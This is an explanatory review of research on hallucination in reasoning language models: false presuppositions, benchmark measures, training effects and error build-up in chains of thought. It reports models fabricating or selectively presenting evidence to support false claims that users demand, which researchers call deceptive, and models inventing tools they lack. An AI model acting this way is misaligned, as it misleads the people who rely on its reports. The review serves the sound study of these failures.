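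The researchers ran six models from 2025 with reasoning on and off (or, for GPT-5 Mini, at medium and minimal effort). Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. The table gives the share of false claims that each model rejected at the two ends of the scale.

| Model | Neutral, reasoning off | Neutral, reasoning on | Demand, reasoning off | Demand, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
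| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7% | 78.8% | 15.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.7% | 80.0% | 36.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.2% | 78.9% | 46.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 79.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7% | 84.7% | 57.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 84.0% | 45.3% | 58.8% |

With reasoning on, GPT-OSS 20B rejected 79% of the false claims when the question was neutral, but 30% when the user demanded a report. Missing knowledge can't explain most of this drop, because the claims were the same. A user who orders a report confirming something might want persuasive writing, which partly excuses the model, but someone who reads the report later would still find a false claim presented as fact.

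Reasoning also made the models more decisive, in that they gave fewer neutral responses. This hurts when a claim is partly true and a neutral response is the right one. On such claims, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 7.9% for GPT-OSS 20B and from 18.5% to 5.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The two Qwen models started at 5% to 7% and improved slightly.)

The five levels come from an earlier paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, in which Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi found that models of the GPT-4 generation agreed with 23% to 32% of false health claims. The reasoning models in the new study failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, but that study covers more subjects, so the two ranges don't show a trend. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues report that models also often miss false assumptions in cancer patients' questions. All six models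 in the new study are smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Inventing evidence to complete the argument

Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 failures by hand to see how the models had come to support a false claim. They read 30 from GPT-OSS 20B and 30 from Qwen 3 32B at each of the four levels above neutral. In 57% of the failures, the model expressed doubt somewhere in its reasoning. They report that in "82% of these instances" the model made small errors while assembling evidence, and that these errors spread through later steps to a confident, wrong conclusion. "These instances" could mean all 240 failures or only the 57% with expressed doubt, and the rest of the paper doesn't clarify which. Errors spread in about 197 failures on the first reading and in at least 112, or 47% of the total, on the second.

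In 43% of cases, the model presented evidence selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, it fabricated evidence, almost always at levels 3 and 4. Those two levels accounted for 120 of the failures, so the rate of fabrication there was probably close to one in four. When a user asks for an article with evidence and none exists, the model can fulfill the request by inventing some.

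The researchers call the selective use of evidence "deceptive behavior". Yu and colleagues would want evidence of an intent to mislead before using that word, because a false statement can also result from ignorance, bad inference or the pressure of rewards.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, had earlier found invented support in a more controlled setting. They questioned DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, about the documents that define internet standards, where they could check each claim. In one experiment, they put three false statements in every question and collected five answers to each question. The model corrected all three errors in all five answers for only 92 of 863 questions. For 484 questions, at least four of the five answers left some error uncorrected.

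Even in those 484 cases, most of the false claims the model adopted were its own. It produced about five per chain and adopted nearly three of them, compared with fewer than one planted error. It adopted 26% of the planted errors and corrected or rejected the rest. In some chains, it identified a planted statement as wrong but then made up technical facts that supported the question's premise. The paper gives no count of these chains.

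Lu and colleagues explain this with a model of confidence. Suppose that a claim appears at one point in the chain (c_p) and that the model returns to it later (c_q). The change in confidence is:

conf(c_q) − conf(c_p) = α · f + (1 − α) · g

Here f is the effect of the surrounding reasoning, which can strengthen or weaken the claim, and g is a pull towards the user's prompt, which grows as the claim's meaning gets closer to the prompt's. The weight α sets the balance between f and g. If α is small, the model can become more confident in a claim that echoes the question each time it reflects on that claim, without any new evidence.

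This account is plausible, but the team did not measure confidence or estimate α. They read the chains and judged whether the model seemed to be growing surer, which they list as a limitation of the study. In a second experiment, with no planted errors, they counted explicit reflections and hedging words such as "perhaps". Chains that led to wrong answers averaged 9.3 reflections and 37 hedging words, compared with 4.4 and 17 in a control group of correct chains. Hedging normally signals doubt, so these counts show that the model kept returning to its claims, but not that its confidence rose.

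The comparison has other weaknesses. The wrong chains were longer, and adjusting for length reduces the hedging ratio from 2.2 to 1.6. The wrong chains also answered questions built from fixed templates, such as one asking when a given document was published, while the control group answered open "why" questions. Trying to recall a half-remembered date might well produce more uses of "perhaps" than explaining something does, regardless of any change in confidence.

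The team also edited chains to correct a false claim, then let the model continue. The model accepted 71.8% of the edits, but the false outcome was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. Yu and colleagues caution that the two percentages have different bases, so dividing one by the other does not give the chance of recovery after an accepted edit. In many of the chains Lu and colleagues examined, the model rejected the correction and then introduced new errors.

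It is still unclear whether a claim's relevance to the question influences a model more than the support for the claim does. Yu and colleagues (October 2026) rate the evidence for this idea as limited or mixed, because studies define relevance and support in different ways. They propose an experiment that would vary relevance and support separately within one task, using matched wording, and record which claims the model endorses.

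## Do reasoning models hallucinate more than models that answer directly?

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model for safety. In the card, OpenAI (2025) gave results for PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. The older o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions, o3 on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. Researchers soon began citing these figures as a sign that stronger reasoning brings more hallucination.

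All three are reasoning models, though, so the figures don't compare reasoning with answering directly. o3 also got more questions right than o1 (59% against 47%). OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and called for more research into the cause. It had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the gap between o1 and o3 was smaller, with hallucination rates of 44% and 51%.

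### Several measures under one name

OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but o1's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to only 63%. Both are therefore presumably shares of all the questions, and o1 gave no definite answer to the other 37%. On that reading, 100 questions divide like this:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Wrong | 16 | 33 | 48 |
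| No definite answer | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong, as a share of all those not right | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong | 31 | 26 | −12 |

Write c for the number of right answers, w for wrong ones and n for the rest. Three common measures are then:

- accuracy = c / (c + w + n)
- wrong answers per question = w / (c + w + n)
- wrong answers among questions not answered correctly = w / (w + n)

o3 does better than o4-mini on wrong answers per question (33% against 48%) but worse on wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right (80% against 75%). Someone who will act on whatever the model answers needs to know how often it is wrong per question. The share w / (w + n) is more useful for finding out whether a model recognises what it doesn't know. On that measure, o1 was far ahead of both newer models, because it declined to answer much more often.

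*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that measures these quantities separately. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Its leaderboard uses "hallucination rate" for w / (w + n), counting partial answers in n. It also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

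A low hallucination rate in this sense doesn't make a model useful. A model that declined every question would score 0%. A later version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model running without reasoning. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the model correctly answers a question it used to decline, n falls by one while w stays the same, so w / (w + n) goes up.

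### Accuracy after different kinds of training

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with versions that answer directly, using SimpleQA and an easier question set, TriviaQA. It grouped the models by whether developers had trained them with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. Here are two pairs from each group, with the percentage of right answers before and after the arrow.

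| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.1-8B → DeepSeek's fine-tuned version | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
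| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.3-70B → DeepSeek's fine-tuned version | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gained accuracy on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. All three models trained with reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy on TriviaQA, and two of them also lost accuracy on SimpleQA. The five models trained with fine-tuning alone lost between 0.4 and 9.6 points of accuracy, averaged over the two sets of questions.

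Yao and colleagues connect the losses with two behaviors. In *flaw repetition*, the model makes repeated attempts that differ in wording but follow the same faulty reasoning. For instance, a model trying to recall who won a prize might keep starting from the same wrong year. In *think-answer mismatch*, the chain points to one answer but the model gives another. The final answer is then an added claim, even if the steps before it are well supported. Flaw repetition was more common in both groups with a single training stage, and mismatch was a particular problem after reinforcement learning alone.

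Despite its title, the study measures accuracy, which counts a failure to answer the same as a false answer. A model that repeats itself until it reaches its output limit scores the same as one that confidently names the wrong person. This matters most for MiMo-7B, whose 30-point fall on TriviaQA could be largely due to broken output, since Yao and colleagues found that models like it tend to get stuck repeating themselves.

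The groups also differ in more than their training. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses one model with reasoning switched off and on, so both sides have had the training. DeepSeek-R1's developers started from the base version of V3, but the study compares R1 with the finished chat model because the base version was too expensive for the researchers to run. It compares most of the single-stage models with the base models they came from. Two of these models share a base, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 64.1% on TriviaQA. The version with fine-tuning alone scored 63.0%, and the version with reinforcement learning alone scored 58.5%. A two-stage model built on the same base would test the study's explanation most directly, but the study doesn't include one.

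For DeepSeek's models, the AA-Omniscience results from Artificial Analysis separate wrong answers from questions left without a full answer, which accuracy alone doesn't do. Out of 100 questions, the original V3 got about 25 right and 67 wrong, while R1 got 31 right and 62 wrong. The number without a full answer hardly changed (8 and 7), so the gain in accuracy came mostly from replacing wrong answers with right ones. But R1 was no better at withholding an answer when it didn't have the right one. Both models gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of the questions they failed to get right.

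### Inventing tools

Many models can also use tools, such as a web search or a program that looks up an order. A model without a suitable tool should report that it has none, but it may instead invent one or use an irrelevant tool as if it were suitable. This failure differs from misremembering a fact, and there is more direct evidence that reasoning training causes it.

Experiments have tested this by giving a model a task with either no tools or only irrelevant ones. As reinforcement learning makes the model reason better, it hallucinates tools more often, roughly in proportion to its gains on ordinary tasks. Practice at using tools can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears when the model is trained on other material, such as mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning produces it too, as does asking a model to think step by step instead of answering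 directly, without further training.

Changing the instructions makes the model invent fewer tools, and so does direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. But both also make the model less useful on tasks it could have done. With these methods, it seems hard to reduce a model's tendency to act when no tool fits without also reducing its willingness to act when one does.

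### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Comparing settings of the same model removes differences in size and knowledge, because the parameters stay the same. Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience results at more than one setting for many models from early 2026 and before. The results in the table run from less reasoning to more. The third column is calculated from the other two measures.

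| Model and settings | Right | Wrong | Wrong among those not right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1: none → high | 29% → 38% | 64% → 32% | 90% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: off → max | 45% → 46% | 42% → 33% | 76% → 61% |
| GLM-5: off → on | 23% → 27% | 34% → 25% | 44% → 34% |
| GLM-4.6: off → on | 21% → 27% | 52% → 69% | 66% → 95% |
| Kimi K2.5: off → on | 23% → 34% | 37% → 42% | 48% → 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: low → high | 47% → 56% | 45% → 40% | 85% → 91% |
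| GPT-5.2: none → medium → extra high | 29% → 38% → 44% | 43% → 38% → 45% | 61% → 61% → 80% |
| GPT-5: minimal → low → medium → high | 28% → 37% → 39% → 41% | 62% → 47% → 49% → 49% | 86% → 76% → 80% → 82% |

In every row, the model gave more right answers with more reasoning, which fits Gekhman and colleagues' earlier finding that thinking helps a model recall facts. The effect on wrong answers depended on the model. GPT-5.1 gave half as many wrong answers with high reasoning effort as with none. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z AI, gave many more with reasoning because it almost stopped declining to answer. The share of questions without a full answer fell from 27% to 4%. Its successor, GLM-5, gave fewer wrong answers with reasoning.

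With high effort, Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers and more right ones, yet its hallucination rate rose from 85% to 91%. The number of questions without a full answer fell from 8 in 100 to 4, and wrong answers made up a larger share of those that remained. The hallucination rate alone would therefore make the model look less reliable with high effort.

More effort did not steadily raise or lower the number of wrong answers either. For GPT-5, nearly all of the drop in wrong answers came between minimal and low effort. GPT-5.2 gave its fewest wrong answers at medium effort. At extra high, it gave 6 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per 100 questions than at medium, as it attempted questions it had previously left unanswered.

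These rows show the range of results and are not a representative sample. A little over 50 models on the leaderboard appear both with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, the hallucination rate fell for slightly more than half of them and rose for the rest. The test has 6,000 questions, so chance can't account for gaps as large as those for GPT-5.1 or GLM-4.6.

### Questions about a simulated world

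AA-Omniscience tests memory, while *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of situations described to them. In its simulated environments, a program has access to every fact, so it can mark answers without a human or a second language model. In one environment, a character moves through rooms on a grid. The 839 questions about it range from whether an object is present to what will happen when a fire spreads or something presses on a floor plate.

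Two Claude models answered these questions both without thinking and with a medium amount of thinking. The figures are the percentages of answers that contained a hallucination.

| Type of question | Opus 4.6, off | Opus 4.6, medium | Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Perception (what is visible now) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Memory (what the model saw earlier) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
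| Cause and effect | 20.1 | 25.2 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Uncertainty (some have no knowable answer) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Combined | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

Thinking changed the overall result by half a percentage point, but it had larger effects on two kinds of error. With thinking, both models made fewer than half as many errors about what was in front of them, but about a fifth to a quarter more errors about cause and effect. The overall result changed little because questions about cause and effect are a small part of the test, probably around a tenth, judging by the averages.

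One possible reason for the increase is that some of the harder levels contain notice-boards that contradict what the character has seen. Models should trust the character's own observations, but Liu and colleagues found that they consistently rely on the notices. A model that thinks for longer may find more reasons to believe a notice. Nobody has tested that explanation on these questions, and the results could also come from simple mistakes in working out several events in a row.

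HalluWorld counts any claim that is false in the simulated world as a hallucination, whether the model invents a door or misjudges where a flood will spread. An invented door is an added claim, but misjudging the flood is an invalid inference if the model was told the rules and applied them wrongly. The increase in hallucinations on cause and effect could consist entirely of invalid inferences.

The same results also show that comparing whole groups of models can exaggerate how much reasoning reduces hallucination. Liu and colleagues compare a cluster of reasoning models, with overall hallucination rates of 5.0% to 8.1%, with GPT-4o and most of the open models, whose rates are about twice as high, at 12.6% to 15.4%. But Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 score 5.9% and 7.2% with thinking switched off, so their general strength seems to matter more than reasoning.

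### Things that don't exist

The only good response to a question about something that doesn't exist is to say so or decline to answer. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created material for more than 60,000 such questions by recombining parts of real names. One invented name, "Methods in Intelligent Human", sounds like an academic conference. They excluded any name that appeared in a collection of web pages, books and papers containing more than 2 trillion pieces of text. Their hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model doesn't abstain.

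Averaged over six small, widely used models, the rate was 16.2% when the models were asked whether the thing exists and 33.4% when they were asked what its name means. Models that can recognise an invented name will still explain it if the user assumes the thing exists, much as models in the study of false presuppositions accepted claims that they rejected when asked neutrally.

Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models often abstain less than smaller general-purpose models. However, they compared different models, and the two they chose for studying reasoning may not be typical. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had only fine-tuning and lost accuracy in Yao and colleagues' tests. GPT-OSS-20B rejected the fewest false claims of the six models in the presupposition study when users demanded a report.

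The six small models also differed greatly. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 7.3% of the questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%, so whether a model reasons can't be the main factor in its score. Some of the low rates reflect general caution, since the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

### Rewarding a model for declining

One plausible reason that training encourages guessing is the way it scores answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it argued that rewarding right answers without penalising wrong ones gives models and their developers an incentive to attempt every question. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer scores answers in the same way.

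The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns p on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing pays however small p is. Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points. Guessing earns

p − k(1 − p)

on average, which is more than 0 only if p > k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%.

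A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model can make a reasonable estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Yao and colleagues found that models with a single training stage had lost some of this ability. The probabilities they assigned to their answers matched the answers' actual chance of being correct less closely, and the numbers inside the network held less information about whether an answer was right. Models with both stages did better. A penalty might therefore mostly make a badly calibrated model decline questions at random, including ones it could have answered.

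Results from recent models suggest that developers can reduce false answers without losing correct ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher. Both are reasoning models and ran at maximum effort, so something other than the amount of reasoning caused the difference. It could be the training, the model's size or its data, but the published results don't separate these.

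By contrast, The Decoder reports that the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 5, released earlier in 2026, rose by 14 points to 50% because the model answered more often when it was uncertain. Its net score still improved by 7 points over Opus 4.8. This resembles the change from o1 to o3, except that Opus 5's extra right answers outnumbered its extra wrong ones.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with a revised version, removing questions that had become too easy or had been made public and correcting ambiguous ones. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out, models answer its 3,000 questions without tools, so they can't look anything up. The leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* behave very differently:

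- **Claude Fable 5.1**, at maximum effort, has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 70% of those it failed to get right.
- **Gemini 4 Carbon**, at high effort, has the best net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together these imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.
- **Gemini 4 Argon**, also at high effort, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on net score, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

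A model can therefore reason at high effort and still give very few false answers. Fable gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. By the formula above, Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Is the training or the thinking responsible?

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 differ both in their training and in whether they write a chain of thought. Switching reasoning on and off in GPT-5.1 changes only whether the model writes a chain, because both settings use parameters shaped by reasoning training. If that training made the model more inclined to guess, the effect would be present in both settings, and comparing them would not reveal it.

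For factual questions, results with reasoning turned on and off don't support the idea that reasoning generally causes more false answers. Reasoning tends to raise accuracy, and whether it also increases the number of wrong answers depends on the model. Models in the presupposition study likewise mostly rejected more false claims with reasoning on. HalluWorld shows that the effect can also depend on the kind of question, even within one model.

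The evidence that training increases hallucination is strongest for invented tools, where errors rose as researchers increased the amount of training. Asking for step-by-step thinking also produced some of the effect without extra training, so training isn't the only cause. For factual questions, Yao and colleagues' results make it likely that some training methods do harm, especially reinforcement learning alone, but they don't show how much of the harm consists of false statements. Settling that would require training several copies of one base model in different ways, testing each with reasoning on and off, and counting wrong answers separately from missing ones.

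All of these comparisons except the tool experiments score only the answer. A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences before it answers, and many of them can contain false facts, as they did in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments. A model that answers directly has far fewer opportunities to state anything false. Reasoning can therefore lower the number of wrong answers while raising the number of false claims a reader of the whole chain would see.

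## Do errors build up as reasoning gets longer?

Every step a model writes is another opportunity for a false or unsupported claim to enter. The simplest estimate of the total risk treats the steps like separate rolls of a die. Suppose each step is right with probability p, regardless of the others, and the model never repairs an error. Two steps are both right with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and a chain of n steps is right throughout with probability

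p^n

At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, the figure is about 90%. To find the length at which the chance of an error-free chain falls to some level s, set p^n equal to s and solve for n:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
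| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small improvements matter. A rise from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible chain ten times longer. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had drawn a gloomier conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, which included a slide with the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means that the model writes each piece of text on the basis of the text so far.)

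Now let the model catch and fix a share r of its errors. An error remains only if the model makes one and then misses it, so the effective accuracy per step is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

If p, the chance that a step is correct, is 99% and the model repairs nine errors in ten, the effective accuracy per step is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1, or 99.9%. Over a long chain, a model that errs once in a hundred steps can therefore do as well as one that errs once in a thousand but repairs none of its errors.

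Checking can also lower accuracy, because the model may "correct" steps that were already right. If it does this with probability f, the effective accuracy becomes p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r. With f at only 1%, the result is 98.9%, slightly worse than with no checking, because there are 99 right steps for every wrong one. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary language models often changed correct answers to incorrect ones when they tried to correct themselves without outside hints.

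### Unneeded steps and unequal steps

The basic formula rests on four assumptions, none of which quite holds for a chain of thought: the answer depends on every step, all steps are equally hard, errors are independent, and the model corrects none of them.

Using p^n to estimate how often the answer is right assumes that the answer depends on every step. If only 20 of 100 steps affect the answer, 99% accuracy per step leaves those 20 all correct 82% of the time, compared with 37% for all 100. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that chains with a false fact still sometimes reached the right answer. But p^n is still the relevant number for someone who wants to rely on the claims in the chain as well as the answer.

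When some steps are harder than others, a chain is less likely to be error-free than its average accuracy per step suggests. If 99 steps are each 99.9% likely to be correct and one is 50% likely, the average is 99.4%. A chain with 100 steps at that average would be error-free 55% of the time, but this one is error-free only 45% of the time because the hard step alone halves the chance of success.

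Longer tasks aren't always harder. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and compared each task's difficulty with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. If longer tasks were just more steps of the same kind, a system that completed 90% of 3-minute tasks would complete only about 35% of 30-minute ones (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

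Errors also cluster by problem, so more chains are free of errors than we would expect if errors were independent. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and is 98% accurate per step on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but 57% of its 100-step chains contain no error. Within a single chain, errors can build up faster than independence would predict if one error makes the next more likely.

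### When past errors breed new ones

Sinha and colleagues tested for that with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each standing for a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as right if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so an earlier error doesn't count again.

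Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did the task without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the chance that even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50%. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns.

The longer input alone might explain the decline. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history was fully correct, so length does matter. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because a language model continues text in the most likely way,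 and a record full of wrong sums is likely to be followed by more of them.

Larger models weren't immune. Three with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse as the errors increased. Prompting models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. (Back in 2023, before reasoning models, Zhang and colleagues had described a related effect as "snowballing", in which a model produces further false claims that fit an earlier one.)

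Thinking made a large difference. With it switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. It isn't clear how far this applies to errors inside a chain of thought, because the wrong answers were in earlier turns and the models' reasoning didn't refer back to them. The models may have ignored the errors, which is harder to do within one chain, where later steps have to use earlier results.

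Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. By the formula, GPT-5's result requires no more than about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps.

### Does a single error grow?

Errors might do worse than add up. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, treat a chain of thought as a system in which each step multiplies any existing deviation from correct reasoning and adds some noise. In a simplified version, where the multiplier is ρ and the noise is left out, a deviation d becomes

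d × ρ^k

after k steps. If ρ is 1.05, the deviation is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. If ρ is 0.95, less than 1% of it is left. Li and colleagues consider growth typical of complex tasks, and from it they derive a maximum useful length for a chain. But a model that reliably repairs its errors would have a ρ below 1, so the conclusion depends on an assumption that only experiments can settle.

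In one such experiment, from *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), models predicted what would happen to a simulated company over the next ten steps. The researchers planted a false weekly loss of $5,000 in the description of the company's current state. When a model used each prediction as the input for the next, its score fell by 8 to 14 points. The drop was 8 points at the first step and 12 at the tenth, with no steady rise in between, so the false fact continued to affect the predictions but its effect didn't keep growing.

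A model that wrote out all the changes in one pass, starting from the original description, lost 5.4 points on average after basic training and 1.7 after reinforcement learning. By the tenth step, the loss had almost disappeared. A false fact about something the score didn't cover had almost no effect on any of the models.

### Inserting errors into a chain of thought

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) planted errors in partial solutions to school-level math word problems and had 13 models continue from there, using 100 problems for each kind of change. The table gives the percentage of right answers for seven of the models when the partial solution was correct and when it contained a false calculation such as 3 + 4 = 8.

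| Model | Correct partial solution | False calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

The smaller models often built on errors in the partial solution. In a problem about buttons, the partial solution contained 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 without comment. The larger models mostly corrected such errors, but didn't always say so. In another problem, the partial solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Both Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large reached the right answer, but Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the "typo" and used 33, while Mistral Large recalculated the figure without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong.

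Other changes lowered scores less. A false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered them by 3 points on average, and irrelevant remarks by less than 1. Switching units partway through, for instance from minutes to seconds, reduced scores by about 9 points. Some of that drop is an artefact, since a question like "How long will it take?" doesn't specify a unit. But some models answered in seconds even when the question asked for minutes.

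Von Recum and colleagues ran a more demanding test on nine open reasoning models, using each model's own chains. They cut each chain off at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered the text just before the cut. They then had the same model continue the chain eight times, and counted a recovery if at least five attempts reached the right answer. The test used 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had previously solved.

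They changed the chains in seven ways. Two were meant to be harmless: adding a correct step written by another model, and paraphrasing the chain so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain on a different subject.

Most models recovered almost every time, in all three subjects. Early insertions did more harm than late ones. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, while two of the largest stayed above 99% accuracy after five wrong steps separated by reasoning. When the researchers had one model continue another's altered chain, the result depended mainly on which model continued it. QwQ-32B recovered from errors in 97% of the smallest model's chains, while the smallest model recovered in 67% of QwQ-32B's.

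Recovery had a price. The table shows how much longer the reasoning became, in per cent, for five of the models.

| Model | Correct step added | Wrong step added | False fact added | Wikipedia text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14 | 32 | 66 | 665 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1 | 10 | 15 | 54 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 6 | 9 | 11 | 53 |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 16 | 18 | 167 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 404 | 390 | 392 | 625 |

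Handling a false fact took less reasoning than handling irrelevant text, at least for the larger models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was unusual in that its chains became five times as long even when the added step was correct, so repairing errors can't explain the extra length.

Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to help. They normally appear in about 15% of sentences, a share that rises sharply after an insertion and returns to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing kept the content the same but removed much of this hedging, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Yet Lu and colleagues found more hedging in wrong chains than in right ones. Both results can be true if doubt helps a model recover from an error and hard questions also produce more doubt.

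These recovery rates are probably close to a best case. Every model had already solved every problem, so it was capable of reaching the answer again. Another language model also wrote most of the false material, and its unfamiliar style may have made that material easier to spot. In one example, a model wrote "Wait" after a step that was correct but came from another model. An error that comes from a model's own mistaken belief won't stand out by its style.

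### Early mistakes in planning

Studies of planning find much worse results. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model, by default Llama 3.1 8B, could answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. Every network contained a path to the answer. The paper compared three strategies: choosing the move that looked best at each step, keeping several promising paths open, and looking ahead to see where each move would lead.

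With the two methods that didn't look ahead, the model usually left the right path within the first few moves and rarely got back. Some first moves looked good but led nowhere useful. For example, if the question is where the director of a French film was born, the link from the film to France looks relevant, but the path to the answer goes through the director. When the researchers forced the right first move, all three methods did about equally well, and when they forced a misleading one, all three failed. Looking ahead postponed the first error and made recovery much more common.

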